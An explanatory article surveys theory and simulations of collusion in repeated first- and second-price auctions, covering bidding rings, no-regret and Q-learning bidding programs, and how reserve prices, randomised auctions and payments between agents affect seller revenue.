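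The formula correctly uses a one-off gain of 0.90 for bidders that see only their own outcomes, even though a bidder must bid 0.15 to be sure of beating 0.10. The bidder can instead match the 0.10. Half the time it wins the tie and earns 0.90. The other half it loses, and its rival wins at the expected price and notices nothing. Matching is profitable exactly when a certain win at 0.10 would be. If bidders saw each other's bids, the threshold would be about 0.61.

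Under the second-price rule, the bidder whose turn it is should bid 0.95. The high bid costs it nothing, because the price is still the other bidder's 0.05. But the other bidder now has almost nothing to gain by cheating. The best it can do is to tie at 0.95, win half the time and pay 0.95, for an average gain of 0.025. Its rival would find out even after winning the tie, since the price would jump from 0.05 to 0.95. If the other bidder waits instead, it earns 0.95 in the next auction. The condition is

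γ × 0.95/(1 − γ²) ≥ 0.025 + γ × 0.025/(1 − γ),

and it holds if γ is at least 1/37, or about 0.03. In other words, a bidder that cares about the next auction only 3 percent as much as about this one would still wait its turn.

| Arrangement | Minimum γ with m bids | m = 19 | Very fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal low bids, first-price | (m − 2)/(2m − 3) | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Equal low bids, second-price | m/(2m − 1) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
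| Taking turns, first-price | ½√((10m − 11)/(2m − 3)) − ½ | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Taking turns, second-price | 1/(2m − 1) | 0.03 | 0 |

If the grid included a bid of 1, the last threshold would be exactly zero. The designated winner could then bid its full value, making each turn one of the low-price equilibria of the single auction, so the bidders wouldn't need a threat.

Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the second-highest bid. This makes truthful bidding safe, but it also lets a bidder defend its turn with a very high bid without raising the price it pays. Vickrey's argument therefore gives the seller no protection against turn-taking, and with these numbers the seller would be safer using the first-price rule.

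Two bidders who can't talk may struggle to agree on who wins the odd auctions and who wins the even ones. Banchio and Skrzypacz suggest a more natural version, in which both bid the same amount in the first auction and whoever wins lets the other win the next.

### Rings that can talk and pay

Economists thought second-price auctions were easy to rig long before programs did the bidding. Their theory mostly concerns bidding rings, whose members agree beforehand not to compete. Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that such cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price auctions, and suggested that this may help explain why sellers so often choose the sealed format. With private values, an ascending auction works much like a second-price one. Each bidder stays in until the price reaches what the item is worth to it, so the winner pays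 roughly the second-highest value.

Suppose a ring has two members, with values of 10 and 7, and the only outsider has a value of 4. Under the second-price rule, the stronger member bids 10 and the weaker one stays out, so the price falls from 7 to 4. The weaker member has no reason to break the agreement, because it would have to bid more than 10 to win. Under the first-price rule, the ring gains only if the stronger member lowers its own bid, say to just above 4. The weaker member can then bid 5, win and make a profit of 2.

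This story takes for granted that the ring knows which member values the item most. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, criticise Robinson for assuming that members reveal their values truthfully to each other. They show how a second-price ring can get its members to do so, using a scheme based partly on interviews with ring members and auctioneers. (One retired auctioneer told them that in 40 years he had yet to attend an auction without a ring.)

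Before the auction, each member reports a value to a ring centre, an outsider who acts as the ring's banker. The member with the highest report bids that amount, and the centre advises the others to bid nothing. If the ring wins, the winner pays the seller the auction price. If the second-highest report within the ring exceeds that price, the winner also pays the centre the difference. In the example, the member with a value of 10 pays 4 to the seller and 3 to the centre, for a total of 7, the same as it would have paid without a ring. The members are in effect bidding in a second-price auction among themselves, so by Vickrey's argument none can do better than report truthfully. The centre pays each member an equal share of the ring's expected gain. These shares are fixed in advance, so they don't affect what anyone reports.

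The scheme relies on communication, side payments, and everyone learning who won and at what price. It works for a ring of any size, and for a given reserve price each member gains more as the ring grows.

The seller's best response to a ring is to raise the reserve price. If bidders' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the item is worth nothing to the seller, the best reserve against competing bidders is 0.50. Against a ring of all the bidders, it is 0.58 with two bidders and 0.70 with five. Graham and Marshall found that with fewer than five bidders, the higher reserve can leave ring members worse off than competing under the lower one. With two bidders, each expects to earn about 0.077 in the ring and 0.083 without it. Forming the ring secretly wouldn't avoid this loss, because the seller would expect a ring and set the higher reserve anyway.

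Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, test the seller's choice of rule more carefully. They write that only one earlier study had cleanly compared the two rules for bidders with private information, and it found little difference. It covered rings that include every bidder and can keep their members from bidding. Such a ring sends only its strongest member to bid and buys at the reserve price under either rule.

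They study rings that leave at least one bidder outside. Members can communicate and make side payments before the auction, but the seller announces nothing afterwards. A ring that can only recommend bids can still remove all competition among its members in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction. A ring that can control its members' bids can remove this competition under both rules, provided that joining a first-price ring is profitable. Even then, a first-price ring loses this power if members can bid under another name.

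Suppose a bidding ring in a first-price auction can only recommend bids to its members. If its strongest member bids just enough to beat the outsiders, another member will be tempted to bid more. The strongest member therefore has to bid higher, and another member has to bid just below it to keep it from lowering its bid again. Marshall and Marx propose looking for such pairs of close bids as a sign of collusion. In 434 sealed-bid timber sales that the US Forest Service held between 1983 and 1992, they found 43 with two bids within 1 percent of each other and at least 20 percent above the reserve price. Bidders who aren't colluding might sometimes produce such pairs too, and Marshall and Marx leave a full analysis for later work.

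Lopomo, Marx and Sun (2011), in *Bidder collusion at first-price auctions*, prove the stronger result that, in some simple settings, a first-price ring that cannot control its members' bids gains nothing over ordinary competition.

Theory gives good support to the common belief that second-price auctions are easier to rig than first-price auctions, at least for rings that can communicate and make side payments but can't police their members. People in experiments don't always behave this way. In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* (Agranov and Yariv, 2017), communication and side payments had similar effects under both rules.

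The details of the auction can also matter more than the rule. Marshall and Marx's *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (2009) considers rings in which only the winner owes the others money. If the seller hides who is behind each bidder number, a member can register twice, win under the second number and avoid paying the others. The other members will expect this, which makes the ring harder to form.

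Rings do break up over such debts. At a US government timber auction in March 1985, three companies agreed that Astoria Plywood would win and that the other two would get some of the logs. Astoria won, but the companies never divided the logs as agreed, and the head of one losing company became the government's main witness.

### Without talk or money

*Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) distinguishes weak cartels, whose members cannot make side payments, from strong cartels, which can make side payments and keep newcomers out. It finds that a weak cartel can do no better than have everyone submit the same bid, while a strong cartel in effect auctions the item again among its members. Bidding programs that never communicate and cannot pay each other look more like a weak cartel.

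When values are persistent and equal, as in the calculations above, this doesn't reduce a weak cartel's profit, because it doesn't matter who wins. When values are redrawn, who wins matters a lot. Suppose two bidders' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the reserve is zero. If they compete, their joint profit averages one third. If both bid zero and chance picks the winner, they earn one half. Taking turns also earns one half, since the bidder whose turn it is may have the lower value. A ring that always gives the item to the member who values it most would earn two thirds.

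Repetition lets bidders recover part of the difference, because a bidder with a low value today can let another bidder win in return for a better chance of winning later. Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz (2001), in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, study bidders that don't communicate, don't exchange money and get only limited public information, such as who won. These bidders can do better than taking turns, but they can't capture the full gain. The shortfall shrinks as the number of bidders grows, and a large cartel can come close to full efficiency.

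*Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* adds a restriction on how bidders start out. They see only who won past auctions, and they cannot treat a rival differently from the others until it has won one. Collusion is impossible if their strategies ignore bidders' identities. If strategies do use identities, sufficiently patient bidders can earn about as much from collusion as they could without the restriction, while impatient ones earn less.

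This makes information about winners valuable to colluding bidders. It can even allow collusion in the first-price rings that Marshall and Marx found unable to stop their members from competing. If members learn who won, they can make side payments depend on it, or go back to competing after the wrong member wins. Marshall and Marx therefore advise sellers worried about collusion to use the first-price rule and, if possible, keep the results private.

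That advice seems to conflict with the feedback Google gives first-price bidders. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that such feedback made their simple programs more competitive, but they warn that it could have the opposite effect if advertisers switched to programs that remember recent bids, because those programs might learn to take turns winning.

### What a threshold cannot predict

These results show whether any bidder would want to abandon a given set of strategies. They don't explain how the bidders came to adopt those strategies. Two bidders that always bid 0.95 are also in equilibrium, however patient they are.

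The programs that Banchio and Skrzypacz simulate mostly use a discount factor of 0.99, well above all four thresholds. Repeated-game theory therefore allows low prices under both rules, and if ease of cheating were all that mattered, the second-price seller should be at greater risk of them. In the simulations, however, the first-price seller lost revenue. Banchio and Skrzypacz say that the theory would not have predicted this gap.

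One reason is that their memoryless programs can't follow a rule such as "give way if you won last time". A program with a memory could follow it, but would first have to learn that the rule is profitable. If it starts giving way in every second auction while its rival keeps bidding 0.95, its average profit falls from 0.025 to 0.0125, and it gets nothing in return until the rival starts giving way in the other auctions.

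## Theorems about no-regret learners

Most theorems about learning bidders cover algorithms that evaluate a bid only by what it earns in the current auction. Such algorithms don't usually learn to make threats or take turns. Even so, bidders using some of them pay far less than the second-highest value under the second-price rule, but close to it under the first-price rule. The prices differ because the two rules affect what a losing bidder can still learn.

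### Regret and multiplicative weights

A bidder's regret is the extra profit it would have made by choosing the best single bid in hindsight and sticking to it, if its rivals had still bid as they did. Write u(b, mᵗ) for the profit from bidding b in auction t when the highest rival bid is mᵗ. A bidder that bids b¹, b² and so on over T auctions has regret

R = max over b of Σ u(b, mᵗ) − Σ u(bᵗ, mᵗ).

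A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round, R/T, approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows, whatever the rivals do. Hartline shows that such an algorithm has to randomise, because an opponent that could predict its choices could make each of them a bad one.

The best-known example is multiplicative weights. The algorithm gives each possible bid a weight, starting at 1, and picks bids with probability proportional to their weights. After each auction it works out what every bid would have earned and updates all the weights:

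new weight of b = old weight of b × e^(η × u(b, m)).

The number η is the learning rate. Programmers usually set it near 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a run of a million auctions.

Suppose a bidder has a value of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.001. If the best rival bid is 0.2, every bid above 0.2 would have earned 0.3, so the weights on those bids rise by 0.03 percent. After 10,000 such auctions, a bid of 0.4 is about 20 times as likely as a bid of 0.1. If the best rival bid is 0.7, no bid up to 0.5 would have earned anything, so the weights don't change.

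Multiplicative weights is a mean-based learner. If one bid's total past profit trails another's by more than γT, a mean-based learner plays the worse bid with probability at most γ, and γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Other mean-based learners include follow the perturbed leader and Exp3. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to each bid's total past profit and picks the bid with the highest result. Exp3 is a version of multiplicative weights for own-outcome feedback. The definition does not limit how often a learner plays a bid that has earned the same as the best one.

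### What low regret alone allows

Hartline states that every bidder has no regret if and only if the pattern of their past bids is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint pattern of bids in which no bidder would gain by committing in advance to one fixed bid.

This is a weak requirement. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example for a first-price auction in which both bidders have a value of 1. The bidders always match each other, and they bid 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Each wins half the time. With bids in steps of 0.01, these are a bidder's best alternatives:

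| What the bidder does | Share of auctions won | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the pattern | 1/2 | 0.271 |
| Always bids 0.01 | 1/4 | 0.248 |
| Always bids 0.47 | 1/2 | 0.265 |
| Always bids 0.65 | 3/4 | 0.263 |
| Always bids 0.74 | 1 | 0.260 |

No fixed bid beats the pattern, so neither bidder has any regret. But the average price is only about 0.46, compared with nearly 1 in the one-shot equilibrium. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) reports a result by Feldman and colleagues that first-price revenue in a coarse correlated equilibrium can be as low as 26 percent of the second-highest value, but no lower. Second-price revenue has no such floor, because some second-price Nash equilibria have a price of zero, and every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

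If either bidder alone bid 0.01 more than the pattern each time, it would win every auction and earn 0.53 on average, much more than it earns now. Regret doesn't capture this loss because it compares the bidder's profit only with that of a single fixed bid. Swap regret, a stricter measure, compares it with what the bidder would have earned by replacing every use of one bid with another, such as bidding 0.01 whenever it had bid 0. Learners with no swap regret reach correlated equilibria, and in a first-price auction with known values, the seller earns about the second-highest value in these equilibria.

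Ordinary algorithms are unlikely to end up in the four-bid pattern. Kolumbus and Nisan produce it with programs that follow a schedule fixed in advance and switch to a standard no-regret algorithm if the other program departs from the schedule. Bidders who use two programs with the same schedule have in effect already agreed to collude. Still, the example shows that a seller or regulator can't rule out low prices just by checking that every program has low regret. Nisan and Zerah prove that no-regret programs can likewise sustain arbitrarily high prices when sellers compete on price.

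### Why the second-price seller gets 0.27 instead of 0.50

Kolumbus and Nisan's main second-price theorem needs no schedule or agreement. Two bidders have persistent values, say 1 and 0.5, and both use multiplicative weights. Neither can bid above its value. In the long run:

- the high-value bidder spreads its bids evenly over the range above 0.5, up to 1;
- the low-value bidder keeps making every bid from 0 to 0.5, with higher bids at least as likely as lower ones;
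- the high-value bidder always wins, and its average price is strictly below 0.5.

In simulations of 50,000 auctions, the average price was 0.27, so the seller lost almost half of what truthful bidding would have brought in. Three other algorithms gave similar averages: 0.270 for the exponential version of multiplicative weights described above, 0.26 for follow the perturbed leader, and 0.256 for a variant that gives more weight to recent auctions.

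At first, both bidders bid almost at random. The low-value bidder's truthful bid of 0.5 never does worse than its other bids, so the probability that it bids 0.5 never falls. Whenever it does, the high-value bidder would make a profit of 0.5 with any higher bid and lose the auction with any lower one. The high-value bidder therefore soon stops bidding below 0.5.

From then on, the low-value bidder loses every auction. Every bid it could make earns zero, so its weights stop changing and it keeps whatever mixture of bids it had when its rival learned to win. If that mixture were even, the price would average 0.25. The actual average is slightly higher because the low-value bidder won a few early auctions, which shifted its weights towards higher bids. The relative weights on the high-value bidder's winning bids also stop changing, since 0.6 and 0.9 win at the same price.

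A longer run doesn't help if both bidders use the standard learning rate. Doubling the number of auctions lowers the rate, so the high-value bidder takes longer to learn and its rival wins more early auctions. But each win changes the rival's weights less, and the two effects roughly cancel.

This is bid suppression without tacit coordination, since the low-value bidder gets nothing in return for bidding low. The result is still one of the low-price equilibria that economists usually exclude because the loser's bids are weakly dominated. Multiplicative weights doesn't rule out these equilibria, because the loser's weakly dominated bids don't reduce its payoff against the bids its rival now makes.

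Kolumbus and Nisan expect the loss to be smaller in real advertising markets, where many advertisers may compete and their values vary, but they do not assume it is small. More bidders should reduce the loss, since the price is the highest losing bid. If each loser has a value of 0.5 and bids independently and uniformly between 0 and 0.5, the average price is 0.25 with one loser, 0.33 with two, and 0.45 with nine.

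### Why users would mislead their own agents

Under the second-price rule, an advertiser can gain by giving its own bidding program the wrong value.

Suppose one advertiser has a value of 0.4 and the other a value of 0.5. If both report their true values to their agents, the first always loses. If the first reports a value of 1 instead, its agent becomes the high-value bidder, wins every auction and pays about 0.27 on average, for a profit of about 0.13. Kolumbus and Nisan found that reporting an even higher value was more profitable. An agent with a very high reported value almost never bids below its rival's value, so the rival learns even less and its bids stay closer to an even spread.

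Vickrey's argument doesn't rule this out, because it takes the highest rival bid as given. Over many auctions, an advertiser's report affects which bids the rival agent learns to make, and therefore the price.

The other advertiser could exaggerate too. When Kolumbus and Nisan treat the choice of reports as a game between the advertisers, they find many equilibria. In these, one advertiser reports the highest value it can, and the other reports any value low enough that the winner still profits. The seller gets about half of the losing advertiser's reported value. Because that report can vary widely, Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that they can't predict revenue.

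### Why the same learners pay more under the first-price rule

Kolumbus and Nisan study first-price auctions between two mean-based learners whose values stay fixed from round to round. They prove that if play settles into a stable long-run pattern, the average price is within a couple of bid-grid steps of the second-highest value. If the gap between the values is also large compared with the grid step, the high-value bidder almost always wins.

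The proof rules out patterns in which a bidder keeps using a bid that is weakly dominated by another, given the bids its rival makes. In the four-bid pattern above, a bid of 0.01 earns 0.99 against a rival's bid of 0, while a bid of 0 ties and earns 0.50 on average. Both earn nothing against the other three bids. The total earnings from bidding 0 therefore fall steadily behind those from bidding 0.01, and a mean-based learner drops the bid of 0. The lowest bid in use is then 0.46, which falls behind 0.47 in the same way. This continues until the bids are close to 1.

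In a first-price auction with unequal values, the losing bidder keeps learning that it can profit by bidding slightly more than the winner. Suppose the values are 0.8 and 0.5, and the low-value bidder spreads its bids evenly from 0 to 0.5. The high-value bidder's best choice is 0.4, which wins 80 percent of the time and earns 0.32 on average. The low-value bidder then wins whenever it bids above 0.4, so its weights shift toward bids just above 0.4. The high-value bidder has to bid more in response, and this continues until the low-value bidder can no longer win at a profit.

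With these agents, the first-price auction, rather than the second-price auction, makes it best for users to report honestly. An agent that wins a first-price auction pays about what the other user reported, much as it would in a second-price auction with truthful bidders.

The theorem assumes that play settles down, which isn't guaranteed. Kolumbus and Nisan suspect that the result holds for multiplicative weights without this assumption. In their simulations, bidders with values of 1 and 0.5 reached the predicted price. Bidders with equal values did too, but took a very long time. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (2022), by Deng, Hu and colleagues, proves that mean-based learners reach a Nash equilibrium if at least three bidders share the highest value. If exactly two share it, the bidders play an equilibrium in almost every auction over the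 long run, but their bidding probabilities may never settle. If only one bidder has the highest value, as in the example with 1 and 0.5, some mean-based learners may not reach an equilibrium in either sense. That doesn't imply low prices, but it makes the first-price guarantee weaker than the simulations suggest.

*Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to agents that maximise the value they win rather than their profit, subject to a required return on spending. The results concern how well the auction allocates items, so they don't show whether the seller's revenue falls.

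The first-price rule also does worse when several items are for sale. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two advertisers competing for two slots on a page, where the top slot gets twice as many clicks and each advertiser pays its own bid per click. When the advertisers had equal values, the bids never settled. They rose together step by step until one dropped to nearly zero, and then the cycle repeated. The seller received 31 percent of the total value, compared with 33 percent in the Nash equilibrium. When the advertisers could choose what value to report to their bidding agents, one exaggerated as much as possible, the other reported about 54 percent of its true value, and the seller's share fell to 11 percent.

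### Conditions that bring back truthful bidding

Feng and colleagues' result is much more favorable to the second-price rule. In their model, bidders' values are redrawn for each auction, and all bidders begin with a long exploration phase in which they bid at random. After that phase, any mean-based learner bids its true value with high probability in every auction.

While everyone bids at random, the truthful bid builds a lead over every other bid. It can't lose that lead later, because no other bid ever does better. If the rivals also become truthful, their bids still vary as their values change, so its lead keeps growing. The proof is hardest for the period in between, when all bidders are still learning.

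The theorem gives an explicit bound on how much exploration is enough. With two bidders and ten equally likely values, it guarantees truthful bidding about 99 percent of the time only after about 7.7 million random auctions. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bidders converged much faster.

They also proved that two first-price bidders with evenly distributed values reach the usual equilibrium, in which each bids half their value. Their simulations included deep Q-learning, in which a neural network takes the bidder's value as input and estimates the long-run payoff of each bid. With 100 possible values, these programs reached the standard equilibrium under both rules, even when the network also took earlier bids as input.

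Researchers disagree about why this theorem differs from Kolumbus and Nisan's. Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the difference to the exploration phase, while *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to the changing values. This theorem assumes both, so it doesn't show which one is responsible.

A rough calculation suggests that enough exploration can, on its own, bring the low-value bidder close to truthful bidding. The calculation uses persistent values of 1 and 0.5, a learning rate of 0.001 and a run of a million auctions. While the high-value bidder bids at random between 0 and 1, the low-value bidder's truthful bid earns an average of (0.5 − b)²/2 more per auction than a bid of b. The low-value bidder's average bid is about 0.42 after 100,000 such auctions and about 0.46 after 400,000. Both are well above 0.27, but halving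 the remaining gap to 0.5 takes an exploration phase four times as long. Occasional experiments later on help less. If the high-value bidder picks one bid in a hundred at random, the truthful bid is only about twice as likely as a bid of 0.1 after a million auctions.

#### A loser that learns faster

Aggarwal and colleagues show that the outcome also depends on how fast the bidders learn relative to each other. The high-value bidder needs on the order of 1/η auctions to stop making losing bids, where η is its own learning rate. During that time, its rival's preference for truthful bidding grows by a factor of roughly

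e^(c × rival's learning rate / high-value bidder's learning rate),

where c depends on the values and the bid grid. If the two rates are similar, the factor stays modest however long the run is. If the rival learns faster by a ratio that keeps growing with the length of the run, the factor grows without limit and the rival ends up bidding truthfully.

Suppose that when both bidders learn at the same rate, the low-value bidder is 1.5 times as likely to bid truthfully as to bid zero. If the low-value bidder learned ten times as fast, the factor would be roughly 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This ignores that more aggressive bidding would also make the high-value bidder learn sooner. The seller can't count on the low-value bidder learning faster, though. If the bidders' values come from the same distribution and their programmers choose the learning rates beforehand, the low-value bidder learns no faster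 than the high-value bidder at least half of the time.

A reserve price doesn't fully solve the problem either. It raises the price when the losing bid is below the reserve, but when both values are above the reserve, the losing bid can still be too low. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, with evenly distributed values and any reserve except those at the very top of the range, second-price revenue stays below the truthful level by an amount that doesn't shrink as the run gets longer.

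#### Adding randomness to the auction

The seller can also keep the losing bidder learning by sometimes selling to it. Aggarwal and colleagues call an auction strictly truthful if bidding one's value is strictly better than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. They prove that mean-based learners always end up bidding truthfully in such an auction. No deterministic auction guarantees this when bidders use multiplicative weights with similar learning rates.

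Their example picks one of the two bidders at random and sells to it with a probability equal to its bid. The payment works out as if the seller had offered the chosen bidder a random price between 0 and 1 and sold whenever the bid was at least that high. A bidder with value v that bids b then expects to earn

vb/2 − b²/4,

which is highest at b = v. Any other bid costs it (v − b)²/4. The low-value bidder therefore always has a reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.4, even if its rival never bids below 0.5.

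If bidders with values of 1 and 0.5 are truthful, this auction brings in about 0.31 on average, compared with 0.50 under the second-price rule, and leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time. But the seller needs to use it only occasionally. If the seller uses it for 5 percent of the auctions and the second-price rule for the rest, revenue is about 0.49 on average once the bidders have become truthful.

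The bidders may take a long time to learn. Using more random auctions speeds up learning but costs the seller revenue for as long as the random auctions continue. If a fraction q of T auctions are random, learning takes about √T/q auctions and the random auctions cost about qT in revenue. These two quantities are equal when q is T^(−1/4), for a total loss of about T^(3/4). Aggarwal and colleagues prove that a seller who has to use the same truthful auction throughout can't do much better.

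A seller who can switch once does better by running only random auctions for about the first √T auctions and then changing to the second-price rule. This cuts the total loss from about T^(3/4) to about √T, and no schedule can improve much on that. For a million auctions, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000, though both bounds leave out constants that can be large when the bid grid is fine. The seller must set the time of the switch in advance, because bidders might otherwise change their bids to influence it.

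These results assume two bidders, full feedback and no bids above value. They also solve the problem by replacing the second-price auction part of the time. Under the pure second-price rule, something else must vary, such as the bidders' values, for the likely losers to keep learning.

### Payments between agents

In the results above, agents interact only through the auction. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let each user have its agent make payments to other agents that depend on everyone's bids. They find that users have an incentive to make such payments under both the first-price and second-price rules.

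The second-price auction is an extreme case, because payments between agents can reduce the seller's revenue to zero in the long run. Suppose two users have values of 1 and 0.5. The high-value user can have its agent pay the other agent 0.01 whenever the other agent bids zero. Without this payment, the other agent would earn nothing from any bid, so even 0.01 makes zero its best bid. The high-value agent then wins at a price of zero and keeps 0.99. To keep its own agent bidding its true value, the high-value user also commits it to a very large payment if it bids anything else. This arrangement is very nearly an equilibrium for the users, and the payment for bidding zero can be arbitrarily small. The result holds for any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ, and for any no-regret learners.

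The first-price rule is somewhat better at preventing low bids. A tiny payment isn't enough under this rule, because the low-value agent could outbid a winner that lowered its bid. Kolumbus and colleagues find that the high-value user does best by offering to pay the other user half of that user's value, or 0.25 in this example, whenever that user's agent bids zero. Each agent then mixes bids between 0 and 0.25. The high-value user's average profit rises from 0.50 to about 0.56, and the low-value user's from zero to 0.25. In the corresponding Nash equilibrium, the seller's revenue falls from 0.50 to about 0.10. Simulated agents made each bid about as often as in that equilibrium.

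Payments can also lead ordinary learners to the worst first-price outcomes. For two users with values of 1, a payment of about 0.37 produces the same distribution of bids as the coarse correlated equilibrium with the lowest possible revenue. Kolumbus and colleagues write that in the almost ten years since Feldman and colleagues found such equilibria, nobody had described a natural process that reaches them.

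These low bids are deliberate, unlike those that multiplicative weights produces by itself. A seller could try to ban the payments, but it would have to detect them first, and they may take place on a system it doesn't run.

### Learners that avoid dominated bids

The mean-based condition excludes some sensible algorithms, including multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time. Nisan and Zerah's class of domination-avoiding learners is broader, because its members have to drop a bid only once another bid has done better in nearly every past auction. The class includes mean-based learners, multiplicative weights with a falling rate, and all algorithms with no swap regret.

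So do versions with a limited memory, if they run a separate domination-avoiding copy for each situation they can remember. This matters for turn-taking, which is very stable under the second-price rule once bidders have adopted it. A domination-avoiding learner could remember who won last time, but each copy would still evaluate a bid by its immediate payoff, so the prospect of winning the next auction would not lead it to give up the current one.

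Such learners eventually drop the bids that repeated deletion removes, so two second-price bidders who each have a value of 1 and choose bids from the grid from 0.05 to 0.95 must become competitive. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. If the rival already bids 0.95, bidding 0.95 earns only 0.025 more per auction than bidding 0.90. At a learning rate of 0.001, multiplicative weights would take about 120,000 auctions to make 0.95 twenty times as likely as 0.90.

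A small difference in values also breaks the guarantee. If one bidder's value falls from 1 to 0.95, deletion stalls, as it does with values of 1 and 0.5, and any bid from 0.05 to 0.95 by that bidder is consistent with the theorem. The price of 0.27 under multiplicative weights shows that this is more than a gap in the proof. The losing bidder avoids every bid that has usually done worse than another, as the definition requires, but all of its bids have done equally badly.

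Q-learners can fail to be no-regret learners. Nisan and Zerah explain that a Q-learner with a memory adds the profit it expects from later rounds to what it earns now, so it may keep choosing an action that does worse than another in nearly every round if it has learned that switching leads to tougher competition.

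## Simulations with Q-learning bidders

The claim that software bidders compete under the second-price rule but not under the first-price rule comes from simulations that Banchio and Skrzypacz published in 2022. They had two Q-learners bid against each other a million times for an item worth 1 to each. Under the second-price rule, both ended up bidding 0.95, the highest bid available, so the seller received 0.95 per auction. Under the first-price rule, the seller received 0.24 on average. Equilibrium theory doesn't predict this gap, since bidders this patient could sustain low prices under either rule.

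### How a Q-learner bids

A Q-learner keeps one number, Q(b), for each possible bid b. It estimates the program's total future profit if it bids b now and makes its best bid in every later auction. After each auction, the program updates the number for the bid it has just made:

new Q(b) = (1 − η) × old Q(b) + η × (r + γ × highest Q).

Here r is the profit from the auction, γ is the discount factor and η is the learning rate. Banchio and Skrzypacz set γ to 0.99 and η to 0.05, so each new result gets a weight of 5 percent and the weight of older results gradually shrinks.

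Suppose both programs keep bidding 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average, so Q(0.30) settles around 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35. From there, a win raises it by 0.0175 and a loss lowers it by the same amount, while the Q-values for the other 18 bids don't change. Because of this asynchronous updating, a program's estimates for bids it rarely makes can be badly out of date.

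The program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random to test it. In the main simulations, the chance of a random bid starts at 2.5 percent and falls so quickly that each program makes only about 125 random bids in a million auctions. Most of the exploration comes from the starting estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz set higher than any profit the program could make. Whatever the program bids at first, its estimate for that bid falls, so it moves on to another one. With these settings, this early exploration lasts tens of thousands of auctions. Apart from the 19 numbers, the programs store no information about past auctions.

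### Results under the two rules

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations under each rule and discarded the few runs in which either program's preferred bid changed during the last 1,000 auctions. Every second-price run ended with both programs bidding 0.95. The first-price runs also ended with equal bids, but the level varied widely from run to run. Runs of 10 million and 100 million auctions gave nearly identical results.

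The first-price programs stay at 0.30 in the main simulations because they have almost stopped exploring, so it's a little misleading to say that they converged. Two programs that kept exploring couldn't stay there forever, because if one always bid 0.30, the other would eventually learn that 0.35 pays more.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested whether fading exploration was the whole explanation by running 100 million auctions in which each program kept picking a random bid once in a thousand auctions. The second-price programs still bid 0.95 most of the time. The first-price programs kept moving between low bids without settling. Fading exploration therefore explains why a first-price run stops at a particular low bid, but not why the bids are low.

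### Is it the dominant strategy?

An obvious explanation is that bidding 0.95 is a dominant strategy under the second-price rule, while the best bid under the first-price rule depends on the rival's bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation with payment rules between the two, in which the winner pays a weighted average of its own bid and the losing bid. A format number from 1 to 2 sets the weights. At 1 the winner pays its own bid, at 2 it pays the losing bid, and at 1.8 the losing bid has a weight of 80 percent.

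Only format 2 has a dominant strategy. In every other format, a bidder does best to bid one step above any rival bid that is low enough. If the dominant strategy were what kept bids high, competition should break down as soon as the format number fell below 2. But the programs remained fully competitive in formats close to 2, and competitive runs became gradually less common as the number fell further. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the stated result and the rest of the argument support this one.)

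This is their most informative test, and it shows that competition doesn't require a dominant strategy. But it doesn't rule out every explanation based on the game being simple. A short calculation shows that, on this grid, repeatedly deleting strictly dominated bids still leads to a bid of 0.95 in many of the intermediate formats.

Let w be the weight on the losing bid, so that the format number is 1 + w. As under the first-price rule, the only single bid that could strictly dominate 0.05 is 0.95. If both bidders choose 0.05, each earns 0.475 on average. Against a rival bid of 0.05, a bid of 0.95 earns

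1 − 0.95 × (1 − w) − 0.05 × w = 0.05 + 0.90w.

This is more than 0.475 if w is above 0.472. Once both bidders have deleted 0.05, the condition for deleting 0.10 is slightly easier to meet, and the same goes for each higher step on the grid. Deletion by single bids therefore leaves only 0.95 when the format number is above about 1.47, and deletes nothing when it is below that.

The programs were reliably competitive in formats where this simple deletion still works, so the test can't separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of being able to delete bids. But deletion stops working abruptly at 1.47, while the simulations became less competitive gradually, so deletion is unlikely to be the full explanation either.

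### Three other tests

Another possibility is that programs have trouble finding a better bid under the first-price rule. If both bid 0.35, each earns 0.325 on average. Under the second-price rule, a program could then earn 0.65 with any of the 12 higher bids on the grid. Under the first-price rule, only the six bids from 0.40 to 0.65 would earn it more than 0.325, so a program that tried 0.80 might wrongly learn that raising its bid was a mistake.

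Banchio and Skrzypacz removed most of this difference by letting programs explore only the bids one step above and below their current bid. Under either rule, one of those two bids is then better and the other worse. In 100 runs, the second-price programs reached 0.95 slightly less often than before and the first-price programs bid slightly lower, but the gap in bids between the rules remained.

Second-price programs might be able to sustain low bids but never find them during the long exploration at the start. To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz gave both programs starting estimates that favoured a bid of 0.40 and raised the initial exploration rate to 25 percent. The second-price programs left 0.40 and returned to full competition. The first-price programs also changed their bids but kept them low. This evidence is less convincing than the main result because the published graph shows only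 one run under each rule.

The high exploration rate was necessary because programs with too low a rate never left the bids they started with. Even though low bids are unstable in a second-price auction, they can therefore last, at the seller's expense, if both advertisers start with programs that are tuned to bid low and rarely experiment.

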